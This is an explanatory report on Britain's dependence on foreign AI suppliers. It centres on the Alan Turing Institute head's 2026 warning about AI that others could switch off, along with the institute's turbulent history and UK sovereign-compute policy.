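# The Turing Institute head's warning about AI that others could switch off

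## What the head of the Turing Institute said, and how AI can be switched off

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national centre for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science, and the government is its main funder. On 10 October 2026 the Guardian published an interview in which the institute's head, George Williamson, told the journalist Dan Milmo that the country should not "depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control", or on ones that somebody else could limit or turn off. Stan (2026) reported the remarks the same day in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, for the technology news site The Next Web. Williamson, who took over the institute this year, used to run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies.

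Williamson had a recent example. In June a US government order led the American company Anthropic to shut down its two most capable models for all customers, including British ones, until the start of July. He said that "political and commercial pressures" could both leave Britain without access to AI when it wanted it, and he named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas where organisations have already built AI in. He argued that Britain should therefore have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He accepted that the institute cannot match the budgets of the big AI companies, but he thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups and be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing" (frontier labs are the companies that make the most capable models).

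He also doubted the claim that AI might wipe out humanity, and said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote. His worry in this interview was that people could lose a service they have come to need. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has voiced a similar worry that Europe risks losing access to both American and Chinese AI.

The word "solely" makes Williamson's statement a request for a fallback, meaning a system kept ready to take over some of the work when the preferred one is unavailable. A hospital could satisfy him and still use an American model every day. Without "solely", he would be telling hospitals and ministries to stop using American models, and so to give up most of the best ones. The Next Web omits the word from its headline, "UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off", and from the article's opening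 sentence, which also adds the word "foreign". The quoted sentence does not mention nationality, and it applies equally to a British company's model that no outsider can inspect and that the company can turn off.

### The layers of an AI service

When a doctor or an official types a question into an AI tool, at least five things have to work, and several companies usually own them. The application is the program on the screen. It passes the text to a model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, stored as a file. Someone has to load that file onto specialised chips in a data centre with enough power and cooling. Most organisations rent the chips and data centre space from a cloud company. A hosted model runs on its supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download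 and run on their own machines.

Blocking chip sales is the slowest way to apply pressure. *Sovereign AI* names American dominance of advanced chip design as one obstacle to national control, and the US government can block sales through export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners. But chips already installed in a British data centre would keep working. The data centre would be affected only when it needed replacements or its owner wanted to expand.

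The British government has the most power over the data centre because it is on British land and uses electricity from the British grid. The operator or a power cut can still shut it down.

Cloud companies can act much faster, since suspending a customer's account takes minutes. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, together hold almost 80% of the British market, according to Computer Weekly, with Google third. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in July 2026 puts the three firms' share of the world market at almost two thirds, and the only non-American companies among the eight largest are Chinese. A customer who switches from one big American cloud to another still has a supplier under US law.

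The same three firms sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe and promise to keep customers' data in European data centres. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American company to hand over data that it holds abroad. In June 2025 French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, and he said no. The Act covers disclosure, not stopping a service, but in both cases the location of the computers does not determine which government's orders their owner must follow. *Sovereign AI* (2025) argues more generally that rules on keeping data at home leave a country still dependent on foreign clouds and on models trained by others.

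Whoever holds the weights of a hosted model can refuse requests from a whole country or a single customer, and can retire or replace the model. The application company can also end its own product. It is often a small firm that rents its model from a much larger one, so it cannot keep its product running if the larger firm stops providing the model.

According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), losing control at one layer limits control at every layer above it. A British company that owns its application and stores its data in Manchester may still have nothing to sell if the American model behind it is switched off. The paper also distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it). A ministry with a good contract but no engineers has only legal sovereignty.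 *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, a policy brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, likewise treats data centres, models and applications as separate points at which foreign control can affect British operations.

### How access ends

A government order works through the supplier. The state makes it illegal to serve a hospital, for example, and the supplier complies, so the state doesn't need access to the hospital's computers. The June directive worked this way. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic on 12 June instructing it to "suspend all access" to the two models by foreign nationals.

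In an earlier, smaller example, Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States placed him under sanctions. Microsoft acknowledged a process that "resulted in the disconnection of" the court's "sanctioned official", but said that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Kimberley Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts too. American companies that serve a sanctioned person face fines, and their staff may face prison, so they have reason to cut off service even if no official orders them to.

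The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, argues that President Trump could shut down the UK's government by switching off American-owned IT in a quarrel over trade or Greenland. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that the administration would choose to do this. These positions are compatible, because the first is about what Washington could do and the second is about what it would want to do. The record so far supports the first. American law has cut off named individuals, and an American order has cut off particular models because officials feared what those models could do. Britain was not the target in either case, but British users still lost the models, which suggests that hostile intent is the wrong thing to look for when judging the risk.

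A supplier can also choose to cut off access itself. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told Parliament that Elon Musk's decision to turn off Ukraine's Starlink satellite internet during an attack on Russian forces was a warning about dependence on the cloud. Access can also end for commercial reasons, because companies routinely retire old models and can run out of money. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) introduces a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski. They write that a country might also lose its AI because some frontier labs have fragile finances and depend on huge amounts of investment.

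A supplier can also double its fee at renewal, or change its contract terms to forbid a use it used to permit. These changes probably get less attention than they should because nothing visibly breaks. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) advises companies to plan for changes in access terms and permitted uses as well as in availability. The customer can leave, but as Onwurah's committee has argued about public-sector technology in general, that may mean buying out a long contract and converting data from a format that only the old supplier uses. Economists call this lock-in, and it leaves the customer little choice but to accept a price rise.

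Withholding updates takes effect more slowly still, because the customer keeps its current model and only misses the next one. Washington did this briefly when it restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but left the older models in place. The restriction lasted twelve days, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026). That did little harm to anyone summarising documents, but a year-long restriction would do more harm to a team defending a network against attackers who have the newer model.

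Systems can fail without anyone deciding to switch them off. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and many GP practices in England lost the system that holds their appointments and patient records. Many organisations owned the machines that crashed, but ownership did not protect them because the supplier could still change the software overnight.

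### A hospital on the morning its supplier stops

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that reads a patient's record, perhaps hundreds of pages, and writes a one-page summary before the ward round. A small British company sells the tool, but the model behind it is American and runs on remote servers.

At seven in the morning the application sends the first record to the model, with a key that identifies the customer. It receives an error message instead of the summary that came back within a minute yesterday. The hospital's own system still holds the records and every summary the tool has already written, but the hospital can no longer generate new ones. Doctors read the records themselves, and the round runs late. The effect depends on how long the tool has been in use. In the first month everybody remembers the old way of working, but after three years the hospital may have planned its rotas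 around the time saved.

The application company can switch its software to another firm's model, which might take an afternoon. The hospital then has to check that the new model does not leave out allergies or mix up two drugs, arrange a contract covering patient data, and redo the clinical safety documents that NHS rules require. Unless somebody did this work in advance, it will probably take weeks rather than hours. If the second model is also American, the order that stopped the first may stop it too.

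ITPro's *UK firms accelerate ‘sovereign AI’ plans* describes a survey of 500 IT decision-makers in five European countries, in which more than two thirds of UK companies said they have an exit strategy in case their main AI provider restricts access. Red Hat, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result because it sells software for organisations that want to run AI on systems they choose. Companies with an exit strategy may also not have a second model that has already passed their checks.

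If the hospital had instead downloaded an open-weight model and installed it on its own servers, the summary would still arrive at seven. This would be true even if the developer had gone bankrupt overnight or received an order from its government, because the developer cannot access the hospital's copy.

The hospital has to pay for hardware and staff to do this. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. That requires two AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which leaves 20 gigabytes for the records the model is reading. Engineers can compress each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces the file to 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip. Even when compressed this way, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes. The hospital would need at least seven such chips, plus spares and someone on call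 who can replace them.

A hospital that downloads a model may still depend on companies that can switch it off. If the application has to confirm its licence with its maker's server each morning, it will stop working when that server does, even if the hospital has its own copies of the weights. If the hospital runs the model on rented American cloud computers, the model's developer can no longer switch it off, but the cloud company can. That is still an improvement, because the hospital can move the model elsewhere if it kept a copy and can find available chips.

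Woodward and Rogoyski favour a middle option, in which frontier models run on local machines as protection against a "foreign kill switch". The developer would have to agree, and a company whose main asset is its model weights has reason to hesitate before letting copies leave its premises.

The table follows the same hospital through other kinds of trouble.

| What goes wrong | Hosted model | Downloaded weights on the hospital's own servers |
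|---|---|---|
| A foreign government forbids the developer to serve Britain | The tool stops, possibly the same day | The tool keeps working; later versions may never arrive |
| The developer raises its price or narrows its terms | The hospital pays, switches or stops | Nothing changes if the original licence is permanent |
| The developer withholds new versions | The old version works until the developer retires it | The old version works indefinitely, and ages |
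| The developer's data centre or the hospital's internet link fails | The tool stops until someone repairs the fault | The tool keeps working |
| The hospital's own AI server fails | Nothing changes | The tool stops until the hospital repairs it |
| The British government bans the model | The tool stops | The hospital must turn it off itself |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. According to the University of Surrey, the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own users' access to Chinese open-weight models. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington. Nobody could delete the hospital's copy, but using it would break the rules.

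Having the model's weights also affects Williamson's other complaint, about systems that "we can't inspect". A hosted model can change without the customer noticing. If the hospital has the weights, it can run the same thousand test records through the same model every month and compare the results, and a regulator can do so without asking anyone. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, argues that public bodies need this power over the hundreds of systems already in use in places such as NHS trusts and welfare offices, where an audit now depends on the vendor's consent. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* similarly argues that if the armed forces cannot work out for themselves how a system fails, they are relying on the vendor's word. But the Bennett School also lists the training data among the things an auditor needs, and developers of open-weight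 models often keep that to themselves.

### What people mean by "sovereign AI"

People in this debate mostly use the term "sovereign AI", which in its broadest sense means AI that a country can keep using, inspecting and changing without permission from another country or a company. They disagree about how much of it must be built domestically.

In *Sovereign AI*, the strict requirements for sovereignty include owning data centres, computing power and chip fabrication, and controlling the interfaces through which programs reach a model. Hardly any country could meet them, and the paper recommends a more pragmatic approach. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a scale, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. It also cites Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which distinguishes data sovereignty (whose law governs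 the data) from cloud sovereignty (where the data is stored and who can access it). The hospital in the example could have had both and still lost its summaries.

British officials have defined AI sovereignty in several ways within a year. When Onwurah's committee asked for a definition, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), described sovereign capability as ensuring that the UK "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", with domestic infrastructure and companies able to compete with incumbents. That aim is mostly industrial, and her answer does not discuss losing access to foreign models. Two months later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defined AI sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to ensure continued access to critical inputs. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, speaks of having enough influence, according to EconoTimes'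 *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*.

Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* emphasises a country's freedom to choose and treats trying to build everything at home as an instinctive mistake. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI*, says Parliament should ask whether the country has "reliable, sovereign access to the frontier". ai@cam sets a more demanding test, the capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to national priorities, and asks whether British policy so far amounts to sovereignty or "managed dependence".

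Britain would need a different policy under each of these meanings. Under Trager's wording, a treaty guaranteeing British access to American-hosted models might be enough, if it held. Under Narayan's, Britain could depend on foreign models as long as it had something the other side wanted badly enough. Neither approach would be enough on its own for Williamson, because both let someone else switch the AI off, and he wants AI that needs nobody's permission. But he asks for only some AI of that kind, and judging by the interview, he would not require it to run on British chips.

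Companies that sell AI technology have also helped to shape the term. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines posts tagged "sovereign" on the corporate blog of Nvidia, the American chipmaker, from 2019 to December 2025, and material from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It cites earlier research that found that Nvidia was among the first and main promoters of the phrase, and argues that such firms present sovereignty as a technical problem that their products can solve. A government that takes this view may buy Nvidia chips for a national data centre, but will then need an American export licence, or at least American goodwill, to replace them.

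## How the Turing Institute came to focus on national resilience

The institute that Williamson took over this year began as a centre for data science. In June 2013 the Council for Science and Technology urged the prime minister to set up a national centre for research on algorithms. "Big data" was popular in Whitehall, and in the 2014 Budget the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for an institute in memory of Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer. It started work in 2015, headquartered in the British Library in London.

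The government left the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, to set up the institute. The council is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. It ran a competition and chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick as founding partners. Each university contributed £5 million, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £10 million over five years for research on engineering. With the Budget money, the total was £77 million. Eight more universities joined in 2018.

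The institute is legally a private, not-for-profit body and a charity. The five founding universities and EPSRC formed it as a joint venture. Its trustees, who are also its directors, include independent members and one nominee from each founding member, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Jane Hillston appointed to the Turing's Board of Trustees* (2024). A minister cannot give it orders as he could a government department. But it is funded mainly by public grants, so a minister who is unhappy with it can put its next grant in doubt.

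In 2017 the institute added AI to its remit at the government's request. EPSRC awarded it £10 million for 2021/22, and the 2024 Spring Budget provided £100 million over five years for work on healthcare, the environment and defence.

### The argument over its record

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five years after the institute took on AI, and critics say it caught the institute unprepared. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay, makes this criticism in the most detail. The writer, probably the technology commentator Alex Chalmers, interviewed current and former staff, research funders, academics and civil servants, but names almost none of them. He had published the essay by early April, and Alec Muffett put a copy on his blog in May.

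He traces most of the trouble to the decision to build the institute out of universities. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs elsewhere and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. One former member of staff said that some fellows treated it as "a fancy coffee room". Each partner university also had a liaison director, whose real job, the essay claims, was to win back as much money as possible. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. Together, the universities paid in £13 million and took out at most £13.8 million, so their contributions paid for very little that belonged to the institute itself.

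The institute also took paid work from companies, forecasting demand for flights with British Airways and improving game recommendations for Samsung. The essay raises the question of why a national institute was doing jobs that a company could have bought from a consultancy, though it does not fault the quality of the work.

The charge about AI itself is that senior British computer scientists had made their names in other branches of the field and did not expect much from deep learning, the method behind today's language models. According to the essay, nothing the institute published before early 2023 mentioned language models, and its *Turing 2.0 institute strategy*, published in March 2023, mentioned them once in 66 pages. In that document the institute promised to direct data science and AI "towards the public good", and it chose health, the environment and national security as its areas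 of work. A former government insider also complained that the institute took 18 months over a technical analysis for the Covid response, by which time the pandemic had ended. The insider thought a competent team would have needed one month.

The Covid story has a single, unnamed source. The complaint about language models is easier to check, and the institute's leaders answered it at the time. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who directed its foundational AI research from 2022 to 2024, said that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". His reply is weaker because British national newspapers had covered OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. Adrian Smith, then chief executive, pointed to the briefings and training that the institute had given officials, but these came after ChatGPT's release. By November 2023 ministers had set up a separate body close to the frontier labs, the AI Safety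 Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models for serious risks. The essay attributes that decision to dissatisfaction with the advice from universities.

An independent panel commissioned by EPSRC to review the institute's first five years gave a kinder official verdict at the time. In a foreword to the *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), EPSRC welcomed the panel's recognition of "the excellent work done by the Turing since its inception". The panel recommended five more years of funding. It also backed the focus on defence, the environment and health together, according to Research Live (2024). But Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance not fit for purpose* reported that the panel called the way the universities governed the institute a "hindrance" to its national role.

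Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked at the institute, defends some of its achievements in a set of slides, *Ten years of Turing* (2025). He is proud of its team of research engineers, who write software for scientists, and of the Turing Way, an open handbook on doing data science that others can reproduce. Project Bluebird, in which the institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic control company NATS apply machine learning to air traffic control, won an engineering prize in 2025. Yet Crowcroft calls the original arrangement "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. Since a harsh critic and a loyal insider agree about the set-up, they are probably right. He disagrees with the critics about the government, whose informal pressure, he says, undermined the independence of research.

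The defence work seems to have drawn little criticism, which would have made it a natural choice for a minister looking for part of the institute to save. It had its own team and research agenda, and the essay describes it as the least academic part of the institute and the one real area of strength. A security researcher at Google DeepMind called the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, the most visible defence unit, "the best bit of Turing".

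### The crisis of 2025

The institute was in difficulty before ministers stepped in. In March 2024 it emerged that more than 180 staff had signed a letter about diversity after four men took senior posts. In October the institute began consulting on redundancies that affected about 140 of its 440 staff, and in December 93 employees wrote to the board to say they had no confidence in the leadership.

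Jean Innes, chief executive since July 2023, thought an institute founded for data science had to modernise because AI had advanced so much. In spring 2025 she planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of 101 projects, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. The cuts soon went deeper, and in April the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22 of 104 projects, as the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported.

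Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, at the start of July. He asked it to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first and to change its leadership team to match. He acknowledged that the institute was independent, according to Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. He said it should continue to receive the money to carry out its reforms, but further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, and the government might review its long-term funding in 2026. Employees described this as a threat to withdraw the grant. Kyle's wording was softer, but the institute depended on one funder and so had little reason to risk finding out whether he would withdraw it.

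Kyle wrote soon after the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had accepted a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go on security in a broad sense. When reporters asked whether money for the Turing would count, Downing Street did not confirm it but said this part would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society". The answer suggests why a research institute might find it useful to have "resilience" in its mission.

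The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted to go further than Kyle and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). Two days later, a blog post, *How to reform a National AI Institute* (2025), described the plan to put everything into defence as "simply asset stripping".

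In August staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, they accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing in the charity's mission. UnHerd (2025) attributed the criticism to people aggrieved that the institute had cut their projects. That may explain some of their anger, but the accusations could still be true. Gurr later said that someone independent had investigated them, but did not say who. In March 2026 the Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed the case without opening a statutory inquiry. Formal advice usually means the regulator saw something for the trustees to improve, but it falls well short of a finding that anyone misused money.

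The institute gave way to Kyle on 15 August. Innes and Gurr promised to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They kept health and environmental research where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle the same month. The change of direction went ahead without Innes or Kyle.

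In October the institute announced a new programme and said that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects. Some of these had simply finished, and Girolami had announced cuts on about the same scale three months before the minister, Peter Kyle, wrote his letter. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* therefore seems to give his letter too much credit for the changes. Kyle changed the purpose of the remaining work and how secure its funding was.

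### What might be lost

Christian de Vartavan, who runs a London blockchain consultancy, objected to the new focus in Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*. He argued that the government should have created a dedicated institution for defence AI and left the Turing to its work on health, the environment and public policy. Defence projects need specialist oversight, as well as security clearances and special infrastructure that a civil institute would have to acquire. He feared that ethical governance and openness would suffer when a general research body took on secret work.

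One of the specialist bodies he lists as evidence that Britain already has places for defence AI is a research centre that the Turing runs with the Ministry of Defence and intelligence agencies. This weakens his first point, because the institute did not need to start from nothing. A reader, Peter Chambers, commented under the article that a new group inside an existing organisation is quicker to set up than a new institute and easier to remove if it fails.

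The point about accountability is harder to answer. Outsiders could judge the institute's civil research because they could read it, and much of the criticism of its record came from people who had. The blogger who complained of asset stripping thinks the defence programme has always been strong, but added "at least as much as we can publically know". If the institute does more of its work in secret, Parliament and the public will have to take more of its value on trust.

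A member of the House of Lords asked the government how it would ensure that the institute's new cyber-defence programme did not affect funding for its other AI research. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces the reply that Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave on 12 November. She said that the reforms would build on the institute's strengths, and that health and the environment remained two of its three "grand challenges". She also welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. Her reply described the strategy as it then stood, but she named no protected sum and no step to protect one. Neither the question nor the reply covered public accountability.

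The strategy did not last long. On 2 April 2026 UKRI published another independent review, whose panel wanted "a clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". Two years earlier, the previous panel had backed three areas. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the institute with clear scientific excellence but reports that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The government's priorities had changed a good deal between the reviews, but the institute's faults had not changed much, since both panels complained about governance.

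The panel recommended "reinstating" external scientific advice and scrutiny, which bears on de Vartavan's fear about oversight. The word implies that the institute had let these lapse just as it was taking on more work that outsiders cannot see.

### Williamson and the new programme

News of Williamson's appointment came in February 2026, some weeks before that review. At the time he ran the gadget-making unit His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC). Such an engineering organisation has to deliver equipment that works for a particular user, and critics of the Turing usually complained that it did too little of this. His background also fitted what Kyle had asked for. HMGCC announced on 11 May that Simon Fabri, who had led its product and engineering teams, had succeeded him.

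When Williamson arrived, much of the senior team had gone. Girolami had been running the institute as interim chief executive, and Gurr had resigned as chair at the start of April to lead the Competition and Markets Authority. Vanessa Lawrence, a former deputy chair, was filling in. UKRI had also given Williamson until September to help produce a plan with measures of success, and someone independent would then assess the plan.

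He did not choose the subject of national resilience himself, though he made it the institute's main focus in October. Stan reported that he meant it to range from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. The October 2025 programme already included a mission to build tools that protect critical systems in energy, transport and utilities from cyber attacks. The institute also planned more work with defence and security agencies on the security of AI systems, on sensors for protection and on assessing strategic threats. It already ran research centres for defence AI and for the use of AI in cyber defence.

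Disinformation is a more debatable priority. The institute's own Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied AI-made disinformation in elections and found little sign that it had made a difference. Its effect might grow as the tools improve, and elections are only one target, but a programme on disinformation would need evidence that the problem is as large as people tend to assume.

In November the institute published a research agenda, *Securing Resilience for the Age of AI*, with five "Transformational Resilience Goals". Retail Times' *UK needs new AI capabilities, as threats evolve faster than our ability* (2026) quotes from the speech Williamson prepared for its launch on 17 November. He warned that a disruption could spread through infrastructure, public services and the economy faster than institutions could respond, and listed climate shocks, geopolitical instability and technological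 change among the causes. Because he included climate shocks, much environmental research could return under a new name. He also said that Britain had rightly "optimised our critical systems for efficiency" for years and now had to do more for resilience. A fallback for AI involves the same trade-off, since it costs money every year and may never be used.

It is unclear how much the institute can spend on this work, because neither Lloyd's answer nor UKRI's April announcement included a figure for the new mission. The best guide to its scale is the £100 million from 2024, which was also meant to cover health and the environment. The institute hopes its agenda will attract other research and technology organisations, whose help it will probably need.

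On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress". This was presumably the assessment that UKRI had promised in April. Williamson gave his October interview after his plan was due but before the assessment came out, when he had a strong reason to show that the country needed his institute. His warning about dependence may still be right, but he was also describing work that his funders had told the institute to do.

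## British policy on sovereign AI before June 2026

British ministers began asking for "sovereign" AI more than three years before Williamson's interview. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. In the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" capabilities that would benefit public services. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and on public procurement that would create opportunities for British firms. In the Budget a month earlier, the government had set aside about £900 million more for an "exascale" supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computers for AI researchers.

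By then Britain's best-known AI company, DeepMind, had belonged to Google for nine years. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, notes in a history of British AI policy that politicians reacted little to the sale, and that DeepMind said it sold partly to gain access to computing power. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2% with DeepMind included and 1.9% without it. In 2023 the country had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, behind Italy and Finland, down from third in 2005.

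### Whether to build a British model

In July 2023, two senior figures at the Turing Institute argued for a national capability in *A sovereign AI capability for the UK* (Girolami and Wooldridge, 2023). They pointed out that a few foreign-owned companies controlled the technology, and that British-owned companies had neither the experience nor the means to build foundation models. They ruled out control of the whole supply chain because Britain has no suitable chip factories, and estimated the cost of three less complete versions of a sovereign capability.

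Building a British equivalent of ChatGPT from scratch would take about 100 highly paid researchers and developers. Hiring them would take at least a year, and more realistically two or three. Computers would take six to eighteen months to arrive, and trustworthy data probably two years. By these estimates, the first model was at least 18 months away even with unlimited money, and it would cost more than the taskforce's £100 million. For less than that, Britain could probably pay a trusted company to build models with its own software, using British data in secure British data centres. Licensing a finished product would be the safest choice, but Britain would not own the technology "in any meaningful sense".

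Downloading an open-weight model, as the hospital did in the earlier example, was not among the three. But Girolami and Wooldridge did ask what would stop a foreign company from buying a successful British one, a question that later policy has struggled with. They concluded that the capability would need either legal protection or a base in the public sector.

The taskforce's chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who in 2018 had asked whether Britain should have blocked DeepMind's sale or might even buy the company back. But the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* already tied his appointment to the coming global summit on AI safety. The taskforce turned to testing companies' models and became what is now the AI Security Institute. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.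 The first "sovereign" money therefore seems to have gone mainly on the ability to inspect AI, which is half of what Williamson says Britain needs. It did not give the country a model of its own, and public bodies went on buying finished products.

### The Action Plan of January 2025

Labour came to power in July 2024 and within days asked Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had advised Sunak on the taskforce, to write a new plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with 50 recommendations. The government accepted most of them in full the same day.

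Clifford divided the compute Britain would need into three parts. "Sovereign" compute is what the public sector owns or allocates. "Domestic" compute is in Britain but privately owned, and "international" compute is abroad, in friendly countries that have agreed to share it. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest and wanted at least twenty times more of it by 2030. One purpose of sovereign compute was to keep AI compute available to critical services "in times of market disruption", which is close to the fallback Williamson asked for 21 months later.

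These definitions do not mention who makes the chips, or the nationality of the private owner. A Microsoft data centre in Wales would count as domestic, although Microsoft would have to obey an American order to stop serving a customer there.

The rest of the plan is more about wealth and influence than continuity. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier by the end of the decade. He did not expect the market to pay for a new challenger to the leading companies, and proposed an approach closer to how Japan's trade ministry steered industry in the 1960s. His fiftieth recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". The government agreed to set up such a unit in its reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and pointed to more than £25 billion of private investment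 in data centres that companies had announced since July.

A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported 38 completed actions. Ministers had named five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. They had also committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold. The report describes computer time for researchers and start-ups but no arrangement for critical services in an emergency.

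### The public supercomputers

By June 2026 the government had two large AI machines to show for its money, and plans for two more supercomputers.

| Machine | Cost | Chips and builder | Position in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | Nvidia chips; Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Running since July 2025 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | AMD chips; Dell | Just launched |
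| Next National Supercomputing Service, Edinburgh | £750 million | Not yet chosen | Tender about to open |
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | A mixture, perhaps with British designs | Due in 2030 |

Isambard-AI is by far the most important for AI. It was the sixth fastest supercomputer in Europe when it opened, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). It has 1,362 nodes, which are computers with four Nvidia GH200 chips each, for a total of 5,448 chips. Each node has about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes after the compression described earlier, so in theory a single node could hold one.

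The university puts the whole machine's speed at more than 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, specifies that this figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers that are good enough for much AI work. The ranking of the world's supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, on which Isambard-AI reached 216.5 petaflops, about a hundredth as much. That placed it eleventh in June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. A fair comparison with a foreign machine requires figures for the same arithmetic.

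The UK Government's infographic *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that public AI compute rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and gives a target of 420 for 2030. Since Isambard-AI alone supplies 21, almost all of the 2025 capacity depended on one American company's chips. Clifford had warned against this dependence and wanted several hardware suppliers. Zenith brought in AMD as a second supplier. In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol's Hazell (2026) describes Zenith as an upgrade of Cambridge's older Dawn machine with about six times its performance. A second supplier gives Britain some bargaining power over price but little protection against an American export control, because AMD is American too.

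Clifford estimated that by 2030 each pound would buy eight times as much computing as in 2025. If so, expanding compute twentyfold would take only about two and a half times the spending, which makes the target look affordable. But he also expected the compute behind frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029. Even if that forecast was far too high, a twentyfold expansion would not keep British public computing level with the leading companies, though it would suit research and perhaps provide a fallback.

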